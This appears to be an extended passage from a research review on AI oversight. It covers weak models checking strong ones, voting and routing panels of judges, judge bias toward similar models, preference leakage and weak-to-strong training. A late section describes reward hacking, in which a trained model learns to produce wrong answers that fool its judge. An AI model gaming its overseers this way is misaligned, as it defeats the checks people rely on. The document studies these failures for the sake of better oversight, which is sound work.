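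Their HELM results suggest that when both models are wrong, a weak and a strong model give the same answer less often than two strong ones do. That doesn't make the weak model a better checker, because it is also wrong more often. Of the questions a strong generator gets wrong, suppose a strong checker also gets 60% wrong and a weak checker 80%. At the predicted agreement rates of 74% and 58%, the strong checker would repeat about 44% of the generator's wrong answers and the weak one about 46%. The two would catch about the same share of errors, but the weak checker would raise more false alarms.

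The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Goel and colleagues that was mainly about training one model on another's labels. They fine-tuned four small models (about 1 to 3 billion parameters) and three larger ones (7 to 9 billion) on 15 two-option language tasks. On average, the larger models were right 86.3% of the time and the small ones 79.2%. At least one model in a pair was right 89.2% of the time.

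These averages imply that the small model was right on only 2.9 of the 13.7 questions per 100 that the larger one got wrong. Flagging every disagreement would therefore have caught about 21% of the larger model's errors and wrongly flagged about 12% of its correct answers. If the models had erred independently, the catch rate would have been about 79%. Nine of the 12 pairs also came from different families, so most errors were shared even when the models differed in both size and developer.

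Even the 21% may be partly luck. The researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a different random half of the data changed about a tenth of its predictions, so a second copy of the larger model might also have corrected some of the first copy's errors. They had also dropped three small models that, on some tasks, were less accurate than the larger models were before full fine-tuning, so the remaining small models were relatively good.

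On Jigsaw, by contrast, a smaller model's disagreements exposed 75% of a larger model's errors. The language tasks were not reversals, since the larger models were more accurate on average. The smaller model's value as a check depends on whether it is good at the questions the larger one gets wrong, and a difference in size seems to add little on its own.

### Skill against difference

Choosing the models that differ most can make oversight worse. On a set of simple factual statements, Gorbett and colleagues found that the pair with the least correlated errors had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the rates were 12.8% and 6.3%. The models in the least correlated pairs were less accurate, and their extra errors outweighed the benefit of differing more.

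Kim and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their simulated job market, where they compared firms' choices with their own ratings of the applicants. Firms hired the best applicants most reliably when they used recent models from five companies. Firms that used randomly chosen models did worse, even though those models' errors were less correlated, and firms that all used the same randomly chosen model did worst. Some variety helped, but not enough to make up for weaker models.

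Tieman and Markou's result doesn't conflict with this, because they compared groups of similar capability. Choosing models that differ is worthwhile when it means giving up little skill. In a reversal, the smaller model is more accurate on the questions involved, and it may also fail on different ones from the larger model.

An overseer choosing a checker should compare candidates on labelled questions from the task, including enough that the generator gets wrong to tell the candidates apart. The best candidate catches the most of those errors at a false alarm rate the reviewers can handle. Developer, size and writing style can help decide which models to test first.

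## Combining the verdicts of several models

An overseer with several checkers needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. The simplest rules count objections. Suppose three checkers judge 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Each checker objects to 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Errors caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Share of flags that are right |
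|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Flag if any of the three objects | 94 | 244 | 28% |
| Flag if at least two object (majority vote) | 65 | 25 | 72% |
| Flag only if all three object | 22 | 1 | 96% |

Flagging an output when any checker objects catches the most errors but nearly triples the false alarms. A majority vote removes most false alarms, because two checkers rarely object to the same correct output by chance. If the three checkers were exact copies, every row would match the top one. Real panels fall somewhere between exact copies and fully independent checkers.

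The any-objection rule suits work where accepting an error does much more harm than an unnecessary review. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested it on database queries written by language models. They ran 15 open models on 82 tasks, picked the six best as judges, and formed all 63 possible committees of one to six members. A committee accepted a query only if every member called it correct. Small committees of strong models let fewer wrong queries through while still passing many good ones, but results depended heavily on which models were members. The five best query writers included a 7-billion-parameter model, CodeGemma, but not the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so size would have been a poor basis for choosing judges. The measured share of wrong queries caught is probably imprecise, because the queries came from the six best models, most of which made few errors.

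### How a majority vote buries a small model's advantage

The main problem for a mixed panel is that a small model may be the best judge of one kind of question and the worst judge of the rest. An example with identical checkers can't show this. Suppose instead that a large generator answers 900 ordinary questions, 45 of them wrongly, and 100 questions from a reversal, 40 of them wrongly. Two large checkers and a small one judge the answers, and their errors are independent within each kind of question. The small checker's rates on the reversal come from Jigsaw.

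| | Ordinary: catch rate | Ordinary: false alarm rate | Reversal: catch rate | Reversal: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each large checker | 60% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Small checker | 40% | 30% | 75% | 10% |

The small checker alone would catch 30 of the 40 reversal errors. A majority vote of the small checker and two large ones catches only 11, because the small checker's objection counts only when a large checker also objects, and the large ones usually miss these errors. With four large checkers instead of two, the vote would catch about 6.

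Giving better checkers more weight sounds like a remedy. By Bayes' rule, an objection multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by *c*/*a*, where *c* is the checker's catch rate and *a* its false alarm rate. An acceptance multiplies the odds by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *a*). If a checker is right with the same probability *q* on correct and incorrect outputs, both effects reduce to a single weight, the *log-odds* of its accuracy:

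w = ln(q / (1 − q))

The overseer adds the weights of the checkers that object and subtracts the weights of those that accept. A checker that only guesses gets a weight of zero. This weighted sum is the best way to combine independent verdicts, provided the overseer also allows for how common errors are.

In the example, the large checkers are right 90% of the time overall and the small one 70%, so each large checker gets a weight of 2.20 and the small one gets 0.85. The small checker can decide the outcome when the large ones disagree but can't outvote them when they agree, so every decision is the same as in a simple majority vote. But if the overseer calculates the weights separately for reversal questions, the small checker gets 1.66 and each large one 0.49, so the small checker outvotes both large ones together.

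*Routing* gets much the same result by sending each kind of question to the checker that is best at it.

| Rule | Ordinary errors caught, of 45 | Reversal errors caught, of 40 | False alarms, of 915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large checker | 27 | 8 | 49 |
| Any objection | 41 | 34 | 331 |
| Majority vote | 25 | 11 | 28 |
| Weights from overall accuracy | 25 | 11 | 28 |
| Weights for each kind of question | 25 | 30 | 33 |
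| Routing: small checker for the reversal, a large one for the rest | 27 | 30 | 49 |

Routing catches 22 more errors than the large checker alone, with no extra false alarms. Even if the router recognised only 70% of the reversal questions and mistakenly sent 5% of the ordinary ones to the small checker, the system would still catch 50 errors, with 59 false alarms.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, measured how much it helps to know which model is best in each area, although for answering questions rather than checking answers. They took three models, one best at general knowledge, one at code and one at maths, and used a further model call to merge six answers into one. On a test drawn equally from the three areas, six answers from the model with the best average gave 59.7% accuracy, and the best of 13 mixtures that ignored the question's area gave 60.0%.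 Taking all six from the best model for each question's area gave 62.7%, with the same model merging them.

Routing questions to different models requires the overseer to recognise, before knowing the answer, when a smaller model will do better than a larger one. This is easy for a visual jigsaw, but impossible for the scattered questions on which small versions of BERT beat large ones.

### Condorcet's theorem and the effective number of judges

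The case for large panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of voters choose between two options, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where the sum runs over every *k* greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*. If *p* is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the group grows. With *p* at 60%, three voters are right 65% of the time, nine 73% and 101 about 98%.

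If *p* is below one half, P falls towards zero instead. This matters for oversight because checkers often miss more than half of a strong generator's errors. If three independent checkers each caught only 17% of the errors, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Qwen3-32B's maths answers in *Variation in Verification*, a majority vote would catch 8%, while flagging every answer that at least one checker rejected would catch 43%.

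The theorem also requires independence. Once the correct answer is fixed, one voter's mistake must not make another's more likely. The *effective number of judges* measures how far a panel falls short of this. If *n* judges have equally variable errors and an average correlation of ρ between them, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single judge. For *m* independent judges it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives

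m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a ρ of zero, *m* equals *n*. For any positive ρ, it can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges join.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MNLI, the main dataset, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives an effective number of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. The fourth column below comes from simulations in which the models kept their individual error patterns but erred independently.

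| Questions | Panel vote | Best member | Vote if independent | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The best judge on the panel for MNLI was Qwen3-32B, one of the smaller models. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The three most correlated pairs were all made up of models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

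The sentence questions probably exaggerate the problem, because people disagree about them too. Each had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. At least 80 people agreed on a label for only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If 45 people chose one label and 40 another, nine judges that all chose the second would count as sharing an error.

For comparison, Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each MNLI item, which makes the labels independent apart from differences between items. Their effective number was still only 5.8, because some items divide people more than others. So unevenness between items accounts for part of the models' shortfall, but probably not most of it. On the 179 clearer items, the nine judges had an effective number of 2.67. Their effective number on RewardBench, which has fixed answers, was even lower than on MNLI.

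The comparison with the best member is also slightly unfair to the panel, since identifying the best member requires labelled examples. The best of nine scores tends to be partly due to luck, but luck can't plausibly explain a 6.5-point lead on 1,000 SNLI questions.

### More independence without a better vote

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five open models of up to 9 billion parameters, using two prompts for each model. The judges' average correlation with each other on RewardBench was 0.206, which gives an effective number of 3.51. They also compared five of these judges, one per model, with much stronger ones. The table gives each group's correlation and effective number on RewardBench, and the accuracy of its vote on RewardBench and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons between responses.

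| Panel | Correlation | Effective judges | Vote, RewardBench | Vote, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The trio had the lowest effective number but the most accurate vote on RewardBench. Effective number describes how much the panel's average error varies, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often a vote will be right. The mixed panel of eleven did best on PKU-SafeRLHF, but it got only about 10 more comparisons right than the trio, out of 300. Its lead over the six strong models may come partly from counting ties as errors, which hurts a panel of six but not one of eleven.

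In this study, small judges' errors on RewardBench differed enough from strong judges' errors to be useful for checking, but the small judges made far too many. The errors of a strong and a small judge had an average correlation of just 0.07. With average accuracies of 89% and 66%, flagging every disagreement between the two would catch about 57% of the strong judge's errors. But it would also flag about 33% of the strong judge's correct choices, so only 18% of the flags would mark actual errors.

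The study also contains direct evidence that majorities outvote correct minorities. The ten-judge majority was wrong on 319 RewardBench pairs, and on 104 of them, removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors would have made it right. This doesn't count the correct majorities that the same removals would have made wrong, and nobody could tell which cluster to remove without knowing the answers. The researchers also trained a program to pick a voting rule using 100 labelled examples, and it chose plain majority voting on each of eight fact-checking sets.

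### A panel that beat every member

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) describe a panel at Amazon that checked labels on 12,726 synthetic product listings. The panel had 21 judges, made by giving each of seven models three different prompts. Each judge decided whether the text supported a stated detail, such as the colour silver for a laptop stand, contradicted it or left it open. The panel's vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

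The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. It averaged 0.36 overall, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Adding models helped more than adding prompts. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

The scoring favoured the panel, however. Each listing came with a label from the program that generated it. When the panel's vote matched that label, as it did for 88.9% of the listings, the researchers accepted the label without having a person check it. An expert later examined 400 of these cases and overturned 12. Correcting for such errors would lower the panel's accuracy by about 2 points. It would lower a single judge's accuracy by less, or even raise it, because some judges had disagreed with the wrong labels. The panel probably beat its members,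 but by less than 3 points.

This panel's effective number was close to that of Kohli's panel, but its vote made about 60% fewer errors than its average member, compared with about 14% fewer on MNLI. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The product questions were also more clear-cut, so when a judge made a mistake, most of the others were more likely to avoid it.

### Small judges against GPT-4

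Much of the interest in panels of small judges comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries*, by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024). They asked three cheaper models and GPT-4 to grade answers against a reference answer, then compared the grades with those of human raters. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
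|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three cheaper models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost less than a seventh as much. Most of its lead came from how well its members did individually rather than from combining their votes. On two of the sets, each member beat GPT-4 on its own, and the panel improved on the best member by only 0.014 and 0.004. On the third, HotpotQA, the panel did slightly worse than Haiku alone.

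The prompt explains much of why GPT-4 appeared to check answers worse than GPT-3.5. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. Telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, about level with GPT-3.5.

### Weighting weak verifiers without an answer key

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for combining weak checkers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 wrote 100 answers to each question, and the paper's system, Weaver, used 33 open models of similar or smaller size to pick one answer.

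| Way of choosing the answer | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Use the top-ranked single verifier | 72.7% |
| Average the scores of ten verifiers | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

Weaver turns verifiers' scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the least reliable verifiers and combines the remaining votes by Bayes' rule. Unusually, it estimates each verifier's reliability from how often the verifiers agree, using almost no labelled answers.

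A simplified version shows the idea. If two verifiers are right with probabilities *q₁* and *q₂* and err independently, the share *A* of answers on which they agree satisfies

2A − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

With three verifiers, there are three such equations, enough to find all three accuracies if each verifier is better than chance. For example, if the first and second verifiers agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, respectively.

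This method gives wrong estimates when verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose the 80% and 70% verifiers agree on 74% of answers instead of 62% because they share some errors. The equations then put the best verifier at 78%, the 80% verifier at 92% and the 70% verifier at 78%. Shared errors may be why Dawid–Skene, a related method, scored 70.7% on Kohli's MNLI items, worse than a plain vote.

Accuracy-based weights barely helped Kohli's panel either. Even when the weights were set using the correct answers, they raised the vote's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to just 72.2%. The judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, which gives log-odds weights between 0.59 and 0.93, so any two other judges could together outvote the best one. The success rates of Saad-Falcon and colleagues' verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 points, so weighting could make a much larger difference there.

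Weaver's results are limited evidence about oversight for two reasons. Weaver chooses the best of 100 answers, which is possible even if a verifier can't tell whether the best one is good enough to accept. Many of its verifiers were also about as large as the generator. Large verifiers weren't essential, since a smaller version with an 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers no larger than that rose from 57.2% with a vote over answers to 70.0% with Weaver. But no verifier in that version was checking a much larger model.

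### Mixtures that lost to a single model

In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several open models answer a request and then had models merge the answers, over several rounds. This method scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues tested whether the variety of models was responsible. A two-round mixture of six models scored 59.1%, while combining six answers from the best of those models scored 65.7%. The best model scored 53.1% alone and the worst 25.4%, so the mixture had replaced good answers with poor ones. They also tried more than 70 combinations on each of three other tests, and found that both the quality and the variety of the answers helped, but quality mattered more.

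Mixing models can still help when they are about equally good. Once 30 answers from a Qwen model on general-knowledge questions had been merged, adding a Llama model of similar accuracy raised the score by about 2 points, but adding a model 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5. The groups of models that Tieman and Markou selected by compression distance also beat other groups of similar capability.

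These results apply only partly to checking. Six answers from one model can correct an occasional slip, but they can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. A different model might expose that mistake, even if it is worse overall.

A vote can discard many correct answers that individual models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right and the worst got 57.7%. A vote of all 15 got 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. No vote or router could score above 98.4%, because every model was wrong on the other 1.6% (the all-wrong rate β).

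That ceiling probably overstates what any rule for combining the answers could achieve. If 15 models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The models weren't guessing on most questions, but some of the correct minority answers were probably luck, and no rule could reliably pick those out.

The vote failed because models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option (87% of them, on average). Routing questions to different models helps only if a model that is worse overall is better on some recognisable kind of question. The ranking of the models was largely the same in every area of law, so routing by area would probably not have helped much either.

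### The baseline and knowing whom to trust

Whether a panel counts as a success depends partly on what it is compared with. On MNLI, Kohli's panel beat its average member by 4.5 points and its best member by 0.2. Verga and colleagues' panel beat GPT-4 on Natural Questions by 0.136 with the original prompt and by 0.038 with the better one. The average member is a fair baseline for an overseer who has no labelled examples and would otherwise choose a judge at random. For an overseer who has labelled examples, the right baseline is the best member with its best prompt, given as many attempts as the panel has judges.

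A vote also treats every question alike, so it works best when the models are about equally good and make mistakes on different questions. A small checker added because it beats larger models on certain questions is deliberately unequal to the rest of the panel, and it is useful on the questions most of the panel gets wrong. The overseer therefore has to identify those questions in advance, and either route them to the small checker or weight the models' votes differently on them.

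When nobody knows which model to trust, the remaining option is to pass disagreements to a person. This has the same trigger as the any-objection rule, but a false alarm leads to an unnecessary review instead of blocking good work. Kohli's results show how much review this can require on ambiguous material. The nine judges all gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items. A person who reviewed the other 681 would see about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but also 430 verdicts that were already right. The remaining 29 errors would get through because all nine judges agreed on the wrong label, which happened on 9.1% of the unanimous items.

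Clearer questions, on which more of the judges agree, need less human checking. More than 85% of the judges agreed on 78% of the Amazon listings, and the vote was right on 98.8% of those by the researchers' own scoring. Where fewer than half agreed, it was right on only 65.1%, so a person should check those listings first. An expert found no errors among 100 listings on which all 21 judges had agreed with the original label, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 3%.

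## Judges that favour similar models, and training on their verdicts

When a checker's verdict only decides whether a person reads an output, a mistake affects only that output. But developers also use verdicts to rank models and train new ones, so a checker's bias can cause the wrong model to rank first or pass into models trained on its verdicts.

### Higher scores for similar models

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, once with answer options and once without. Nine judges then decided whether each free-text answer was right, without seeing the official answer. The researchers used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Their similarity metric, CAPA, measures agreement beyond what accuracy predicts.

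Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model got more questions right on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all models, the correlation between a judge's scores and the judged model's similarity to the judge averaged 0.84.

Accurate models deserve higher scores, and they also tend to resemble the judges more, which explains part of this. A *partial correlation* removes the part of a correlation that a third quantity can explain:

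r(s, j | a) = (r_sj − r_sa × r_ja) / √((1 − r_sa²)(1 − r_ja²))

Here, s is similarity, j is the judge's score and a is accuracy. If similarity and score each had a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy, a correlation of 0.84 between them would shrink to 0.56 after controlling for accuracy. The actual partial correlations were all statistically significant. They were 0.60–0.65 for the five judges with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.35–0.45 for the four larger ones, so smaller judges seem more prone to this bias.

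Some of a judge's preference for similar models probably comes from shared errors, since a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The study can't establish the cause, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing the model's ability.

### Judges and their own families

A judge may also prefer its own family's writing when no answer is simply right or wrong. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families choose between pairs of responses to 194 prompts. No model judged its own responses. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order. The table shows how often each family won, with a tie counting as half a win.

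| Family | Its own judge's support for it | Its own judge's support for the others | Other judges' support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The right way to measure a judge's bias towards its own family is to compare the first and last columns, which keeps the responses the same and changes only the judge. By this measure, every family scored higher with its own judge, by 6.7 percentage points on average, and the Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased. Comparing the first two columns makes the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge fair, but the other judges also rated Qwen's responses highly and Yi's poorly.

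Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for their own model family. On average, judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other text, and adjusting for this reduced the preference by 61%. The order of the responses was a bigger problem, since swapping them changed the winner in 55% of cases.

Two other studies from 2026 found no such advantage. *DistressBench* (2026) scored 25 models on how they support people in crisis, using a panel of one Claude, one Llama and one Gemini model. Eleven of the models came from the same developers as the judges. None of their scores fell much when the researchers removed the related judge, after allowing for the effect on unrelated models. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), better prompts raised an agent's score by 0.069 according to judges from the family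 used for the optimisation, and by 0.129 according to Claude, though on only 12 tasks. Family bias therefore varies, and an overseer can test for it by rescoring without the related judge.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from another developer if that model learned from the judge's own outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write 30,000 training responses. They trained a separate copy of a student model on each set, then had the same three models judge the students against each other.

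Their leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Each student's score is its win rate under its own teacher minus its average win rate under the two teachers, divided by that average. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' scores. If each student wins 62% of the time under its own teacher and 38% under the other, the score is (62 − 50)/50, or 24%. The table gives the scores for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

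| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage didn't occur with every pair of teachers. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the teachers, the score was close to zero for both student models tested. The score also depended on the training method, falling from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of responses instead of writing them.

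The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' writing, but a small trained classifier could tell which of three students had written a response 82% of the time. Rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, so the judges were evidently reacting partly to style. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths.

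A checker from a different developer may still favour the generator's output if the generator learned from that developer's models. Developers rarely publish what their models learned from, so an overseer may not be able to rule this out.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Similarity also matters when one model provides the training labels for another. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model using only a weaker model's predictions. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student at the level of GPT-4 recovered a substantial part of the gap between itself and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. *Weak-to-strong generalization* is the term for a student doing better than its weaker supervisor in this way. The usual measure, which *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) also adopts, is the *performance gap recovered*:

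PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. A PGR of 0% means that the student only matched its supervisor, and 100% means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

Burns and colleagues suggested that the weak labels bring out knowledge the strong model already has, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this explanation mathematically. If that were the full explanation, the supervisor's own knowledge would contribute nothing. Goel and colleagues tested whether it contributes by having their small models label the training data for their larger ones on the 15 two-option language tasks described earlier.

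The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the supervisors' 79.2%. Training on correct labels would have raised it to 86.3%, so these averages give a PGR of about 46%. However, the "weak" supervisors were more accurate than the students at the start because they had already trained on correct labels for the task.

Students gained less on tasks where they were more similar to their supervisor (r = −0.85). But a supervisor that is much more accurate than its student will both differ from it and have more to teach. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which explains only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains.

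More direct evidence comes from splitting the test questions into four groups, by whether the supervisor was right and whether a strong model trained on correct labels was right. The shares below follow from the average accuracies.

| Supervisor | Strong model trained on correct labels | Share of questions | Accuracy of the student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76.3% | – |
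| Wrong | Right | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.8% | – |

In the second row, the student can't have got its right answers from the supervisor, so it must have used its own knowledge. In the third row, the strong model was wrong even after training on correct labels, so Goel and colleagues conclude that the student's 42.2% comes from the supervisor's separate knowledge. This is the most direct evidence that a stronger model can use knowledge that only a weaker model has.

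The 42.2% may overstate the effect, because a second strong model trained on correct labels might also get some of these questions right. Suppose it was as accurate as the first but answered a tenth of the questions differently. With two options per question, it would correct about 5 of the first model's 13.7 errors per 100 questions, or 36%, without any help from a weak model. The benefit is also small, since 42.2% of the third row is about 1.2 questions per 100.

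Later tests show that the gains depend heavily on the task. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), with GPT-2 as the supervisor, a standard method that lets the student rely on its own confident predictions had a PGR of 61% on science questions but −11% on BoolQ, where the student did worse than its supervisor. As with routing, it helped to use the weak model only where the strong one needed it. When the student used its own answers on questions it probably knew, PGR rose to 65% on the science questions and 15% on BoolQ.

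Choosing the most accurate supervisor isn't always best either. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split a supervisor's error into a part L that the student can learn and a part U that it can't represent and so filters out. For a simple kind of linear student,

supervisor's error = L + U

student's error = A + L

where A is the error the student would have even with correct labels. Suppose A is 2 and two supervisors each have an error of 10. If L is 1 for the first and 9 for the second, their students' errors will be 3 and 11. Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can generally reveal which supervisor is better for the student, so the overseer needs some correct labels. Their experiments use only synthetic data, and the formulas may not hold for language models.

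### What a judge's rewards teach

In *reinforcement learning*, a student produces answers and a judge rewards the ones it accepts, so the judge, unlike labels, can't supply an answer the student never gives. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined what students learn this way in 814 training runs. Students with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one earned nothing and "I don't know" earned half a point.

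A judge's knowledge of individual answers carried over very little to new questions. The researchers compared graders that knew the right answers with one that rewarded the student only for giving its own most common answer. The better-informed graders corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions. This result is much less encouraging for small judges than the 42.2%, though the two experiments used different tasks and training methods.

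When a judge rejected most answers to one kind of question, the effect did carry over to new questions of that kind. A Llama student correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, but a strict judge rejected eleven of the answers. The researchers then asked the trained student about former states that were not in the training set, such as the Roman Empire. It declined to answer 98% of the questions it had answered correctly before training. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it answered 94% of those correctly, so it still had most of the knowledge.

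The judge had to be strict because a lenient one rewards so many guesses that the student never learns to abstain. But in a separate test with a more lenient grader, changing only the verdicts on those twelve answers raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The problem didn't show up in overall accuracy and abstention rates.

Using a panel of judges didn't fix the problem. When one of four judges from different developers rejected a right answer, at least two of the others also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. Training on the majority vote of five judges made the two student models refuse to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. If a small judge had been reliable on such a category, the others would have outvoted it, as they would when checking answers to a reversal.

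Other traits may also spread through rewards. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's hidden traits passed to a student through scores alone. The effect was about as strong when the judge came from a different model family than the student.

### Training against a single judge

Rewarding a model for a judge's approval also encourages it to find wrong answers that the judge accepts, a form of *reward hacking*. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen models on GSM8K maths problems with different judges. The table shows the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was right 61% of the time before training. Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of right answers at the start.

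| Judge | AUROC at the start | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, late in training | Model's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.70 | 55% | 99% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.70 | 54% | 91% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.81 | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 61% |

Rewarding the model for correct answers raised its accuracy to 65%, so it could have improved. When trained on the 7B judge's verdicts, it instead learned to write wrong answers that looked right. In one, every step was correct except the last sum, which gave 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted it.

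Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less by the end (r = −0.69). The 0.6B judge was much smaller than the model it was training but solved about as many problems. It was fooled about as badly as the 1.5B judge, so its smaller size didn't clearly make it easier to fool. With so few combinations, Wang could not separate the effect of a judge's ability from that of the gap between judge and model.

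### Training against a panel

A panel should be harder to fool if its members have different weaknesses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with *reward models*, which learn from human preferences to score outputs. They trained five copies of Google's T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, which also affected which text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences, again with different seeds.

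The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more about outputs selected or trained to score well with one of them. Copies with different pretraining disagreed most, which made them more useful together. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, its pick beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% if they differed only in fine-tuning and to 90% if they differed in pretraining. A larger T5 trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, but averaging also did better when the judge was a different model, PaLM 2.

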